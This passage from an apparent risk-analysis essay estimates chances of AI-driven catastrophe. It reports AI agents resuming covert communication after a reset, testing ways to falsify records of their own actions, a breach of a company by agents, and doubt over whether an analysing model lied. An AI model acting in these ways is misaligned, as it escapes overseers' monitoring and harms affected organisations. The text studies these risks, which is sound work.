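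### Adaptation, scale and recovery

The formula 0.06qr assumes that a defence's failure rate is fixed, but an AI system that meets an obstacle may try something else. When tests restarted at OpenAI with a clean software store, the agents were communicating again in less than a day. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small, successful tests of this. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its four incidents, so the behaviour is not universal. Where agents do try to conceal their actions, a monitor's success rate against past attempts will overstate its success against later ones.

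It could also corrupt the incident record that analysts would use for their base rates. There was too much material from the Hugging Face attack for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

A measured rate can also become useless when the scale jumps. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were using it, and within five days about 1,200 had used it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Testing a single agent 1,200 times would not have revealed this. Anthropic's risk report lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. For a catastrophe,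 the harm would also have to grow. The Hugging Face attack mainly affected one company, and no breach by AI agents has yet spread from a company to a country's hospitals or electricity supply.

If the top event is extinction or a permanent loss of control, people must also fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate step that needs its own evidence, since people live in many places and circumstances and some would probably adapt even to a worldwide disaster. We can't estimate the failure rate from history. Humanity has survived every disaster so far, but nobody would be here to count them if it hadn't, so this record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

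An analyst could add a fifth link, s, for the chance that people never recover. If s could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1, the bottom of the range for this route falls from 6 in 100 million to 6 in 100 billion a year, while the top stays at 1.5%.
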